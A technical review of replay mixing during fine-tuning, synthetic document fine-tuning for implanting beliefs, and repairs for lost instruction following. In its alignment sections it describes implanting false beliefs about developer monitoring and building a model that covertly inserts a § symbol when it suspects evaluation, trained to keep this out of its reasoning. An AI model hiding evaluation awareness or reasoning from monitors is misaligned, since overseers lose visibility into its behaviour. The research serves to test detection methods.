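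Recall of the target facts fell at first as the training run grew, then returned to its original level. The models with poor recall still gave sensible but wrong answers, such as the winner of the right award in the wrong year, so they hadn't simply lost the ability to answer. The researchers don't know why recall recovered. Pre-training text may have restored some ability or made the model more receptive to new facts. But the amount of other Wikipedia material and the length of training also increased, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the pre-training text.

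Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found the opposite in small models. They trained a 70-million-parameter model on web text mixed with biographies of 320,000 invented people. When biographies made up 25% or less of the mixture, the model learned almost none of them. At a 20% share, it still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

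The researchers' explanation is that the two kinds of text compete for limited capacity. Let $r$ be the share of biographies, $p$ the frequency of each fact within them, and $F(M)$ the lowest possible loss on web text for a model with capacity $M$. One more unit of capacity lowers the total loss by $rp$ if the model uses it for facts, and by $-(1-r)F'(M)$ if it uses it for web text. The facts are worth storing only if

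$$rp > -(1-r)\,F'(M)$$

Below that threshold, the model lowers its loss more by improving on web text, however long it trains. A larger model has less left to gain from web text, so its threshold is lower.

The threshold should matter less for a large chat model that replays its own answers, because those answers contain little that it hasn't already learned. It may still affect small models and very large sets of documents.

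One remedy is to train on fewer facts and repeat each more often. When Gu and colleagues trained an existing 410-million-parameter model on a mixture with 10% Wikipedia biographies, discarding half the biographies quadrupled the number of facts it learned. Adding short summaries of the key facts, without raising the overall share of biographical material, increased the number by up to 20 times.

Too little replay can also limit learning if the developer has to stop training early because of forgetting. When biographies made up 20% of the training mix, the loss on general text reached the researchers' limit after 20 billion of the planned 32 billion tokens, and the model had learned few of the facts by then.

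### Why did the company assistant learn less?

At Thinking Machines, Qwen3-8B scored 43% on questions about the company after training on documents alone, and 36% when chats were mixed in. The mixed model may have learned less because it saw fewer documents, as it would have if both runs were equally long. Documents made up 70% of its training data, and it gained 72% as much knowledge as the documents-only model. The similar percentages hint at this explanation but don't confirm it, because learning need not be proportional to the number of documents.

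Replay may have brought no compensating gain because the model was overfitting little. Kotha and Liang found their largest improvements with a tiny target dataset that the model could train on up to 64 times before its loss on new text got worse. If the company's model saw each document only a few times, replay had little overfitting to prevent.

Kotha and Liang's test also differs from what a company assistant has to do. Their small models had to predict new text from the target domain, so memorising the noise in their training examples didn't help. A company assistant has to recall particular details from the documents it trained on, and mixing could make that harder if it limits memorising. Mixing in other data can also weaken the beliefs that alignment researchers implant with synthetic documents.

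A test can make replay look better for learning than it is if a model trained without replay loses the ability to take the test. Wang and colleagues trained models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters on a billion tokens of legal text. Without replay, both scored about 24% on the law questions in MMLU, no better than guessing. With replay data they had generated themselves, the models scored 30.9% and 32.0%. The researchers don't report scores from before the legal training, so replay may only have preserved what the models already knew about law. On simpler tests of new facts, replay usually lowered accuracy slightly. For example, a Qwen2.5 model scored 62.6% with 20% replay and 63.3% without any.

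Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation on general chat requests to restore instruction following in the company assistant trained on the mix. Its knowledge score rose from 36% to 41%, although that stage contained nothing about the company, so the model had probably learned more from the documents than its first score showed. It still scored 2 points below the documents-only model, but that gap is not a clean measure of how much mixing reduced learning. The documents-only model followed instructions far worse and never had the same repair, which might have raised its score too.

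## How do alignment researchers use mixing when they train on synthetic text?

Alignment researchers often train chat models on text written by another language model. When they mix in other data, they usually choose web text rather than instruction data. Their main aim is to stop the model from bringing up the new material in unrelated conversations, rather than to preserve its ability to follow instructions. An earlier experiment did mix in instruction data to prevent forgetting.

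### Synthetic chats against sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that instruction tuning increased sycophancy in Google's PaLM models. The 8-billion-parameter model repeated the user's opinion 26% more often after tuning.

To counter this, they turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into simple claims, such as "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. Each training prompt introduced an invented professor who agreed or disagreed with a claim, then asked whether the model agreed. The correct answer depended only on whether the claim was true. The researchers removed claims that a model got wrong even when the prompt left out the professor's opinion, because those prompts could only have taught it to answer at random.

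The researchers mixed five parts synthetic text with one part of the models' original instruction-tuning data, so instruction data made up about 17% of the mix. After 1,000 training steps, the models were 4.7% to 10.0% less likely to match the user's view on questions with no right answer. All but the smallest model also stopped agreeing with users who endorsed clearly wrong sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446.

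Wei and colleagues then varied the mixture for all but the largest model and found that the best proportion differed between their two tests. On the absurd sums, the larger models improved when only 16% of the mixture was synthetic. Adding more synthetic data made little difference, except that performance suffered when it replaced the instruction data completely. On questions with no right answer, sycophancy kept falling as the synthetic share rose, with the largest reductions between 66% and 100%. The five-to-one mixture was a compromise between these results.

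The researchers included instruction data to prevent forgetting, but their results don't show that it did. The five-to-one mixture changed scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard by between −1.6 and +0.6 points. Another 1,000 steps on instruction data alone changed them by between −3.6 and +0.7, so the mixture did no detectable harm. But they report these benchmarks only for this mixture, so we don't know how much the models would have forgotten without the instruction data. Their synthetic examples were conversations rather than plain documents, so there may have been little forgetting to prevent.

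### Implanting a belief with documents

In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers train a model on documents that presuppose a claim, often a false one. If the model then acts on that claim, researchers can use the method to study or control what it believes. They might replace dangerous knowledge with harmless errors, or give a model a false belief about how closely its developers monitor it and see whether it misbehaves. They also deliberately give models hidden properties so that other researchers can test methods for detecting them.

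Researchers usually start from a finished chat model because they want to see how an assistant acts on the belief that the synthetic text teaches, and because repeating the instruction tuning would take far more resources. The method depends on the model applying what it learns from plain documents when it is in a conversation.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, give a detailed recipe, which they used mainly on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 chat model:

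1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with supporting evidence and consequences.
2. Have a language model list types of document that could appear in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, then think of specific documents of each type, write them and revise them once.
3. Put the tag "<DOCTAG>" at the start of each document, and leave the tag out of the training loss.
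4. Add an equal number of ordinary web pages from C4, a public collection, without the tag.
5. Train the chat model on everything with the next-token loss, using LoRA.

The main runs used 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages. The synthetic documents averaged about 500 tokens each, for a total of about 20 million, and cost about $80 per claim to generate.

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, and tested whether the model used them as it would use real knowledge. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For example, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, without mentioning the claim. The model often used the implanted claims. It mostly kept to them even when told that its recent training was false and that it should rely on common sense.

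Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained on documents saying that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

### What goes wrong without web text and the tag

A model trained only on the synthetic documents tends to mention the implanted claim where it doesn't belong. In one experiment, the documents described strong trial results and unanimous approval for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When a user asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy, a model could bring up Relyvrio.

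Such models could also sometimes name the implanted claim when told that they had recently been trained on something false, but they named it about equally often when told that they had been trained on something true. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the topic had become so prominent that it came up in either case, and that the models were not detecting a falsehood.

Adding web text reduced these mentions, and adding the masked tag as well reduced them further. The two work together. For a synthetic document with tokens $d_1, d_2$ and so on, a tag $g$, and a web page with tokens $w_1, w_2$ and so on, training minimises the average over all tokens of the terms in

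$$-\sum_t \log P(d_t \mid g, d_1,\dots,d_{t-1}) \;-\; \sum_t \log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

The model reads the tag before each synthetic document, but the loss doesn't train it to write the tag.

If every training document is about baking cakes, a model fits the data best by predicting, before it reads any of a text, that the text is about cakes. If the training data also includes an equal number of web pages, the best estimate of the probability that a text is about cakes is about 50%. If the cake documents are also tagged, the best estimate is 100% after a tag and close to zero without one. A real model won't learn these probabilities exactly, but they explain why combining the tag with web text works best. They also explain the researchers' finding that the tag is less effective without web text, since the model then never trains on text that lacks the tag.

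The model still states the false baking temperature when asked, even though users' messages don't contain the tag. The tag and the web text mostly affect whether the model raises the subject unprompted. Even with both, the final models mentioned the implanted topics somewhat more often than the original model did.

Slocum and colleagues also tried other ways to limit unwanted mentions:

- They penalised the KL divergence from the original model on the web pages. In a small Qwen3 model, a very strong penalty reduced the mentions and hardly weakened the belief, but the tag worked better.
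- They trained on 8,000 synthetic documents instead of 40,000. This strongly reduced the mentions, but it also weakened the belief.
- They replaced the documents with synthetic chats about the claim, mixed one to one with chats from UltraChat. This can also work well.

The UltraChat version is the closest to mixing in instruction data. It might protect instruction following, but the researchers did not test this. In a separate experiment, synthetic chats implanted a belief as effectively as documents did when the loss included both the user's and the assistant's messages. The belief was weaker when the loss included only the assistant's messages, as it usually does in instruction tuning.

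Mixing can't remove clues that the synthetic documents create. Asking a model whether it held any surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted claim. The documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages, and the model had apparently learned to connect the claim with surprise. The researchers advise anyone building a test model to make sure the documents don't present the claim as unexpected.

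### A constant signal inside the model

Training on one topic also changes a model's internal activity when it reads text about something else. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after this kind of training. They ran both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and calculated the average difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

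$$\bar{\delta}_j = \text{average of } \left(h_j^{\text{after}} - h_j^{\text{before}}\right)$$

Here $h_j$ is the list of numbers that represents the text at position $j$, halfway through the model's layers. When the researchers translated the average difference into words, many of the words were about the new topic, even though the average should reveal little about that topic if training affected only text about it. When they added a larger version of the difference to the trained model's activations, the model's writing became closer in style and content to its training documents. For example, a model trained on false baking facts began writing about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

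The researchers then gave these clues to an automated investigator based on GPT-5, without telling it what the models had been trained on. They tested it on 33 models, 20 of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents. With the clues and five questions to each model, the investigator identified at least the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases. Without the clues, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

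Minder and colleagues suspect that the signal is a form of overfitting. Every training document shares a topic, so the model can lower its loss by always representing that topic, whatever it reads. To test this, they replaced the part of the trained model's activation that lay along $\bar{\delta}$ with the corresponding part from the original model:

$$\tilde{h} = P\,h^{\text{before}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{after}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar{\delta}\,\bar{\delta}^{\top}}{\lVert\bar{\delta}\rVert^2}$$

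The matrix $P$ keeps only the part of an activation along $\bar{\delta}$, and $I-P$ keeps the rest. If $\bar{\delta}$ points along the first of two coordinates, an activation that was $(1,2)$ before training and $(4,3)$ afterwards becomes $(1,3)$.

This edit made the models worse at predicting the synthetic documents, so the signal was helping them predict those documents. It made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary text, as the overfitting explanation implies. The result on ordinary text was unclear for the Gemma model, because unrelated edits of the same kind also disrupted it. The pattern resembles the common shift that Palit and colleagues found when models learned new facts.

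The researchers trained three small models on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 4,000 to 80,000 web pages (ratios of 1:0.1 to 1:2). Even the smallest amount of web text weakened the signal substantially. At 1:1, the investigator could no longer reliably identify more than the broad topic of the training. At 1:2, adding the difference to a model's activations had almost no effect on the topic of its output, although some words about the training topic could still be read from Qwen3 1.7B.

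Mixing in web text also weakened belief in the implanted false facts, most of all in Llama 3.2 1B. That model's signal disappeared at 1:0.1, but its belief also declined. The number of synthetic documents stayed the same, so seeing fewer of them can't explain the decline. Small size alone doesn't explain it either, since Gemma 3 1B is about as small and lost much less. Slocum and colleagues found that neither web text nor the tag strongly affected the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's belief.

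In alignment research, a test model should resemble one that acquired the same property more naturally. Otherwise, a detection method could appear to work by picking up the strong signal that narrow training leaves, then fail on a model trained on varied data. Minder and colleagues therefore recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the property under study.

They also compared the trained chat models with base models, which had no chat training. The differences between them included the effects of both chat training and the synthetic documents, yet the investigator identified the documents' topic about as well as before. The researchers see this as consistent with catastrophic forgetting, but it doesn't show that the models had become worse assistants, because a model could carry a strong topic signal without losing its ability to follow instructions.

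### When researchers want the model to bring it up

Some experiments need the implanted information to influence the model in situations that barely resemble the documents. A model may answer direct questions about a claim correctly but fail to use it while working on a task. For these experiments, researchers sometimes leave out the tag, the web text or both, so that the model recalls the information more readily.

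Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, left out the tag for this reason. They wanted a model that would secretly signal when it recognised a test, so they trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 documents (about 90 million tokens) describing a fictional family of models called X100. In the documents, these models put the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them.

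After training on the documents, the model used § in its reasoning in 56% of conversations where a system prompt identified it as an X100. The system prompt encouraged this, but the researchers wanted far less reasoning about the symbol. They then trained the model on conversations in two further stages to remove that reasoning while keeping the symbol in the final answers. Afterwards, § appeared in the reasoning in 0.5% of conversations.

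The finished model scored somewhat lower than the original on general tests, when neither had a special system prompt.

| Test | Original Qwen3.5-27B | Finished test model |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict, prompt level | 90.6% | 85.2% |
| MMLU | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 95.2% | 92.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 85.9% | 81.0% |

The IFEval loss amounts to about 29 of the 541 prompts. It is much smaller than Qwen3-8B's loss after training on company documents alone, but the two figures aren't comparable because Donnelly and colleagues measured the scores after the later training on conversations, which could have repaired damage from the documents or caused more. That training also taught the model to reason much more briefly, which may have lowered its scores regardless of any forgetting. The median length of its reasoning and answer on IFEval fell from 3,356 tokens to 816.

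After training on synthetic documents, models also have trouble ending their replies. An affected reply typically starts well but then trails off into random tokens or text that resembles a web page. This happened in 2% to 10% of replies from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but almost never in those from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Scores on IFEval and MMLU-Pro can also fall.

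Adding stop tokens to the documents did not solve the problem, even though the lack of an end-of-turn marker seems the obvious cause. This may be because a model can learn to stop at the end of an article without learning to stop at the end of an answer, which looks different and, unlike an article, follows a user's request.

### Could chats do both jobs?

Mixing in only web text is unlikely to preserve the model's ability to answer and stop. The model learns that most texts have nothing to do with the implanted claim, but it gets no practice as an assistant. An experimenter who follows the standard recipe should therefore test instruction following separately, even if the model no longer brings up the claim.

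Instruction data might help with both problems. If the original model answers a request for career advice without mentioning Relyvrio, training the new model on that answer teaches it to leave Relyvrio out too, and to stop once it has answered the question. The UltraChat result supports the first effect, but in that experiment the claim also came from chats instead of documents.

Researchers would need to remove requests related to the claim from the replay data. The original model would probably answer a baking question by recommending 350°F, and training on that answer would directly counteract the new belief.

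To see whether chats can replace web text, researchers could train four copies of a chat model on the same synthetic documents. One copy would get nothing else, one would also get web text, one its own earlier answers to unrelated requests, and one both. Measuring the belief, the unwanted mentions and the IFEval score in all four would show whether the two kinds of replay have different effects. The number of synthetic documents should be the same for every copy, because reducing it also reduces unwanted mentions.

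### Documents about a model's own values

Researchers also use synthetic documents to shape a model's behaviour rather than its beliefs about the world. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes experiments with Google's Gemini 3 Flash that began with a short list of desired traits. The aim was to teach the model principles that would guide it even in situations very different from its training. The work builds on model spec midtraining, in which a model is trained on documents about its intended behaviour before chat fine-tuning. Explaining the reasons for a behaviour, as well as the behaviour itself, can help the model apply it in new situations.

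OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* studies a similar kind of training, using documents divided into a positive and a negative set. One example document discusses an AI deciding whether to report a subtle security flaw.

Researchers who use synthetic documents to teach a model values want the effect to be strong and widespread. A value such as honesty should influence every conversation, whereas a false claim about baking should not affect career advice. Mixing in web text and using a masked tag could therefore weaken the intended effect if they taught the model to treat the documents as a separate kind of text. Training on the documents before chat fine-tuning avoids some of this conflict, because the model then practises answering users after learning from the documents.

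## Can behaviour be kept or restored by other means?

Jindal and colleagues recommend training on the documents first and instruction tuning afterwards. With this order, the model has no chat behaviour to lose while it learns the documents. The drawback is that the instruction tuning has to be repeated.

### Documents first, instruction tuning second

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mix-CPT*, provide figures for what this order costs. They trained the base models Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on Wikipedia, mathematical text or code. They then tuned each one on public instruction data and public preference data. For comparison, they gave the same tuning to base models that had seen no new documents. These are the instruction-following scores:

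| Model | Official chat model | Public tuning, no documents | Wikipedia first | Mathematics first | Code first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.4 | 69.6 | 66.5 | 69.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.8 |

The documents did little harm. Llama lost 3 points after training on Wikipedia, and the other five models scored slightly higher than those trained without documents. Replacing the official tuning with public data lowered scores far more, by 11 points for Llama and 7 for Qwen. This order therefore works well for a company that has its own instruction data and knows how to use it. Anyone else may lose more by repeating the instruction tuning than they gain by protecting it from the effects of the documents.

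Alignment researchers disagree about whether to implant beliefs by training the base model on synthetic documents mixed with pre-training text, then turning it into a chat model. Some think this order is more natural. Others object that post-training is now so complicated that only large laboratories can repeat it properly. One reply is that post-training on public instruction data might come reasonably close to the Llama 3 chat model, and that the effort could be worthwhile if the order makes a big difference to the implanted belief.

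As the scores above show, such a comparison could mislead if the models differ in their instruction tuning as well as in the order of training. This would happen if researchers compared an official Llama chat model, later trained on synthetic documents, with a base model that they trained on the documents and then instruction-tuned themselves. With a fully open model such as OLMo, they could avoid the problem by running the same instruction tuning before the documents in one copy and after them in another.

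### Mixing instruction data into the base model's training

Jiang and colleagues' Mix-CPT combines this order with mixing. The base model first trains on the documents, general instruction data and the preferred answers from the preference data, all as plain text without a chat template. A second stage then teaches the chat format with a small selection of the same examples. Leaving out the template would cause conflicts in a finished chat model, but not in a base model, which hasn't learned a chat format yet.

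The first stage also holds the model near its original predictions. At each position, the method takes the original base model's probabilities, swaps that of its favourite token with that of the token that really comes next, and uses the result as a target:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + (1-\alpha)\,D(q\,\|\,\tilde{\pi})$$

Here $q$ is the distribution of the model in training, $\tilde{\pi}$ is the swapped distribution, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Suppose a document names a company's new director, and the original model gives the former director's name a probability of 0.6 and the new director's 0.1. The swap gives the new name 0.6 and the old one 0.1, and leaves all other probabilities unchanged. The ordinary loss would push the new name's probability towards 1 and all others towards 0.

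Most of the benefit came from the instruction data. When Qwen2 trained on code alone, its score on code tests fell from 60.0 to 41.9. Mixing in instruction data kept it at 58.5, and also using the swapped target raised it to 60.2. Across the six combinations of model and subject, instruction data raised the average score by 1.7 to 5.7 points over training on documents alone, and the swapped target added another 0.2 to 2.1.

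Mix-CPT's advantage was smaller once the models had been tuned for chat. Compared with the usual sequence of training on documents, then instruction tuning, then preference training, Mix-CPT changed the overall average by between −0.5 and +1.8 points and the instruction-following score by between −1.2 and +2.4. The later tuning had evidently repaired much of the damage in both cases. Every model still had a lower average than its family's official chat model.

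The swapped target requires running the original model over the training text, which adds computation. Jiang and colleagues found that applying it to only half the data worked nearly as well. In a test with medical text, ordinary document training reduced the Llama base model's score on MATH from 18.0 to 5.9. The score was 16.6 when the swapped target was applied to all the data and 16.0 when it was applied to half.

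### Adding the difference between two models

Jindal and colleagues found a way to skip the second round of instruction tuning. They subtracted the weights of the original base model from those of the chat model, and added the difference to the base model they had trained on news:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base+news}} + (\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

The sum is done separately for each weight. If a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.53 in the chat model, and training the base model on news lowers it to 0.46, the new value is 0.46 + 0.03 = 0.49.

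The table compares the result with the other Llama 3 models after a billion tokens of news.

| Test | Original chat model | Chat model trained on news | Base model trained on news | The same base model plus the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict, prompt level | 35.3 | 22.6 | 9.8 | 37.5 |
| MMLU | 63.8 | 65.5 | 63.6 | 67.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 39.7 | 35.5 | 35.5 | 40.3 |
| GSM8K, strict | 75.0 | 55.4 | 39.0 | 49.5 |
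| GSM8K, flexible | 75.1 | 68.0 | 47.1 | 73.2 |

Adding the difference fully restored the IFEval score. The new model passed 12 more of the 541 prompts than the original chat model, but this may be chance. The strict GSM8K score was 25 points below the original, but the flexible score was only 2 points below. The new model could still solve the problems but often failed to copy the answer format from the solved examples. Training on news had also weakened the base model's ability to copy the format, and adding the difference did not restore it.

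Rearranging the formula helps to explain why the method works:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{chat}} + (\theta_{\text{base+news}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

The new model is made by adding to the chat model the change that training on the news made to the base model. This did much less harm than training the chat model on the news directly. One possible reason is that a base model gives the chat end marker almost no probability, so training it on the documents does little to lower that probability. Jindal and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

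They also didn't test what the models had learned from the news. The added difference could interfere with new facts, just as document training interferes with old behaviour, so a developer would need to check both the facts and the behaviour.

The difference can come from another version of the same model family. Adding Llama 3.1's difference to the Llama 3 base model gave an IFEval score of 37.5%. Adding Llama 3's difference to the Llama 3.1 base model gave 29.4%, compared with 35.5% for the official Llama 3.1 chat model. Another company had built a model on Llama 3 for answering questions about documents. Its score rose from 20.9% to 32.9% with Llama 3's difference and to 39.7% with Llama 3.1's, but the tests were general and couldn't show whether it was still as good at answering those questions.

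The results for 1.5-billion-parameter models were much weaker. Adding Qwen2's difference to the Qwen2.5 base model raised its IFEval score only from 17.7% to 18.9%, while the official chat model scored 22.0%. Transferring the difference between versions may be harder than repairing a model within one version, but Jindal and colleagues also caution that performance varies noticeably at this size.

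When both sets of weights are available, this is the least demanding alternative to mixing in instruction data, because it needs no such data and almost no computation beyond the document training. A developer could still mix general web text into that training to protect the base model's knowledge.

### Teaching the behaviour earlier

The methods so far take the released models as given. A company that does its own pre-training can also try to make chat behaviour harder to forget. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, tested this by training small models in three stages:

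1. They pre-trained a model on web text, with or without some of the data for the second stage mixed in.
2. They trained it on a specialised dataset of up to 300 million tokens, which contained either music texts or instructions.
3. They trained it on a different dataset, such as chemistry texts, and measured how much it had forgotten of the second.

The models in the main experiments had 135 million parameters. In the first stage, they trained on about 10 billion tokens and saw the specialised data at most once. In the second stage, they trained until the loss on unseen specialised text stopped improving, so every model had a full chance to learn the specialised data.

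Including music texts in pre-training made almost no difference to the loss after the second stage. After the third, however, models pre-trained on music texts had forgotten less about music, and the benefit grew with the amount of music text.

The extra exposure doesn't explain the whole effect. In another experiment, every model saw each music text exactly once, either in pre-training or afterwards. Moving some of the texts into pre-training made the model slightly worse at music immediately after the second stage but better after the third.

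Feng and colleagues explain the result with a two-layer linear network. Take one feature that only the specialised data uses. The network multiplies that input by two weights, $a$ and $b$, and the correct multiplier is $s$. The loss and its gradients are

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(ab-s)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial a} = (ab-s)\,b, \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial b} = (ab-s)\,a$$

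If pre-training on web text leaves both weights at zero, their gradients are also zero, so the network can't learn the feature in the second stage. It can only reduce its loss by changing weights that other tasks share, and the third stage overwrites those changes. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the pre-training data is specialised, the feature has an effective strength of $\alpha s$. When $\alpha s$ is large enough, the network learns the feature early. The third stage never activates the feature, so its gradient is zero during that stage and the feature survives.

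Real networks rarely have weights at exactly zero, so they can usually still learn new features later. But the model shows how two networks could perform equally well after instruction tuning and still forget at different rates.

The evidence for instruction data is mixed at a larger scale. In tests at 1 billion parameters, early exposure to FLAN, an older instruction dataset, did not noticeably improve the balance between retaining the instruction data and learning the next dataset. Early exposure to Tulu 3, a newer and more varied set, did improve that balance when the third stage used music texts. Feng and colleagues measured loss on unseen instruction examples in both cases, so we don't know how IFEval scores would have changed.

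The researchers looked for a similar pattern in OLMo 2, a public 7-billion-parameter model. They trained an instruction-tuned version further on 52 million tokens of chemistry, then measured its loss on 50,000 examples from Tulu 3. Forgetting was smallest on examples that the base model already predicted well. Among examples that the instruction-tuned model predicted equally well, those familiar to the base model showed about a quarter as much forgetting as the others.

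This comparison doesn't prove that familiarity protects an answer from being forgotten, because familiar examples may differ from unfamiliar ones in other ways. But it suggests that developers who have the base weights and no control over pre-training could look for good answers to which the base model assigns low probability, and give them a larger share of the replay data. Nobody has tested this yet.

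A company can also include the documents in pre-training, so that less remains to be learned afterwards. Researchers tested this with 1-billion-parameter models and specialised collections of about 300 million tokens, which made up 1% to 5% of a 200-billion-token run. They then fine-tuned the models on the same collections. The final loss on unseen specialised text was lower than with ordinary pre-training, by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for mathematical proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. Fine-tuning also caused less forgetting of general text.

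However, early exposure gave worse results in long runs when the collection was small (3 million tokens), because the model was trained on it too many times. Most companies have to start from someone else's finished model, so for them early exposure can't replace mixing.

### Limiting how far the weights can move

LoRA replaces a full update of a weight matrix $W$ with the product of two thin matrices:

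$$W_{\text{new}} = W + BA$$

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a full update can change about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, LoRA trains only 131,072. The number 16 is called the rank, and a higher rank allows more complicated changes.

Thinking Machines tried LoRA when it trained Qwen3-8B on company documents. The model learned less about the company and still lost some of its instruction following. This isn't surprising, because even a simple change to the weights can do a lot of damage. Suppressing the end marker, for example, takes a change in only one direction.

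Thede and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma chat models on legal conversations. Raising the rank improved the models' legal performance but also increased forgetting. Raising the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.00001 had the same effect on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model at all three ranks they tried.

Merging limits the change after training instead of during it. In its simplest form, the developer takes a weighted average of the original chat model and the trained one:

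$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-w)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + w\,\theta_{\text{trained}}$$

Suppose the chat and document losses are both quadratic, with the original model at the minimum of the chat loss and the trained model at the minimum of the document loss. If the trained model has weight $w$ in the merge, the merged model has $w^2$ of the added chat loss and keeps $1-(1-w)^2$ of the improvement on documents. At $w=0.5$, it would avoid 75% of the forgetting and keep 75% of the learning. Real losses are less regular, but the calculation shows why merging can be worth trying even though some forgetting always remains and some learning is always lost.

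Thede and colleagues tested the simple average and more selective methods. TIES keeps only the largest changes and resolves conflicts in their direction, while DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest. The balance between legal skill and old abilities varied somewhat between methods, but none improved one without worsening the other. The researchers conclude that limits on the whole model can't separate useful changes from harmful ones.

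Their models learned from conversations, so the trade-off could be better or worse after document training. Either method can be combined with mixing. Drayson's Jupiter-N, for example, used LoRA and replay together. Merging takes so little compute that a developer can try several values of $w$ on a model already trained on a mixture and keep the one with the best combination of scores.

Merging averages weights, which shrinks every change, so the merged model keeps only part of what it learned from the documents. The weight addition that Jindal and colleagues used keeps the whole change, but it requires a separate training run that starts from the base model.

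### Preference training as a repair

Preference training shows a model a better and a worse answer to the same request. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the loss for a request $u$ with a preferred answer $a^+$ and a rejected answer $a^-$ is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{q(a^+\mid u)}{q_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid u)} - \beta\log\frac{q(a^-\mid u)}{q_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid u)}\right)$$

Here $q_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred answer more strongly than the reference model does. Once the difference is large, the gradient almost vanishes and training has little further effect.

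Thede and colleagues reversed some of the losses by using DPO on models that had already been trained on legal requests and answers. On average, the Llama models' instruction following went from 13.5% below that of the original models to 1.7% below. Their coverage of the expected content went from 14.1% below to 4.8% above. The models remained worse at some things, including keeping to earlier commitments in a conversation.

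DPO also made a large difference in medicine. A judge model compared each trained model's answers to patients' questions with those of its original version. The trained models won between 9% and 42% of the comparisons after instruction tuning alone, and between 59% and 87% after DPO. However, the preference data included this kind of medical question, so the result partly measures new learning.

DPO also did much less damage than instruction tuning when used alone. Under matched training conditions, the average change was −2.7% with DPO and −12.7% with instruction tuning. Thede and colleagues suggest that a penalty for moving away from a reference model, whether built in or added, makes such methods less damaging.

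A recovered score doesn't prove that the old behaviour has returned, because a model could, for example, regain coverage by padding its answers. The main preference mixture contained 126,000 examples, about 60% of them general, so preference training is a substantial extra stage. Nobody in these experiments repaired a model trained on plain documents. For now, preference training is a promising addition to mixing for developers who already have suitable data, but there isn't enough evidence to use it as a replacement.

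### Using the original model as a teacher

On-policy distillation needs neither preference data nor good answers. It needs only requests and the original chat model. Thinking Machines used it to repair the company assistant, in a loop with three steps:

1. **Sample.** The damaged model answers a batch of general requests. The default batch has 64 requests with four answers each.
2. **Score.** The original model computes how probable it finds each token of those answers.
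3. **Update.** A reinforcement learning step makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

The loop then starts again with new answers. The score for a token $x_t$ in an answer to request $u$ is

$$r_t = \log \pi(x_t \mid u, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}) - \log q(x_t \mid u, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $\pi$ is the original model and $q$ the damaged one. Take the earlier example, in which the original model would stop with probability 0.9 and the damaged model stops with probability 0.5. If the damaged model stops, the score is $\log(0.9/0.5)=0.59$. If it continues, the score is $\log(0.1/0.5)=-1.61$. The average is −0.51, which is the reverse KL divergence with its sign changed. Training to raise the average score therefore brings the two models closer together.

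Each token's score depends on everything before it. If the damaged model fails to stop and starts a news article, the first stray word is heavily penalised. Later words may receive little penalty, because the original model would also be likely to continue an article once it had begun. Thinking Machines saw this pattern in a reasoning problem, where the teacher penalised the phrases that led the student to a wrong final answer but not the answer itself.

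Unlike replaying saved answers, the method avoids the sampling noise that probably lowered Qwen3-32B's IFEval score, because every token scores exactly zero when the two models' predictions match.

Thinking Machines applied the repair to the model it had trained on the mixture of documents and chats. The IFEval score rose from 79% to 83%, recovering 4 of the 6 points lost. That gain is about 22 prompts from one run, so it is less certain than the benefit of mixing. The score on questions about the documents rose from 36% to 41%, so there is no sign that the repair erased what the model had learned.

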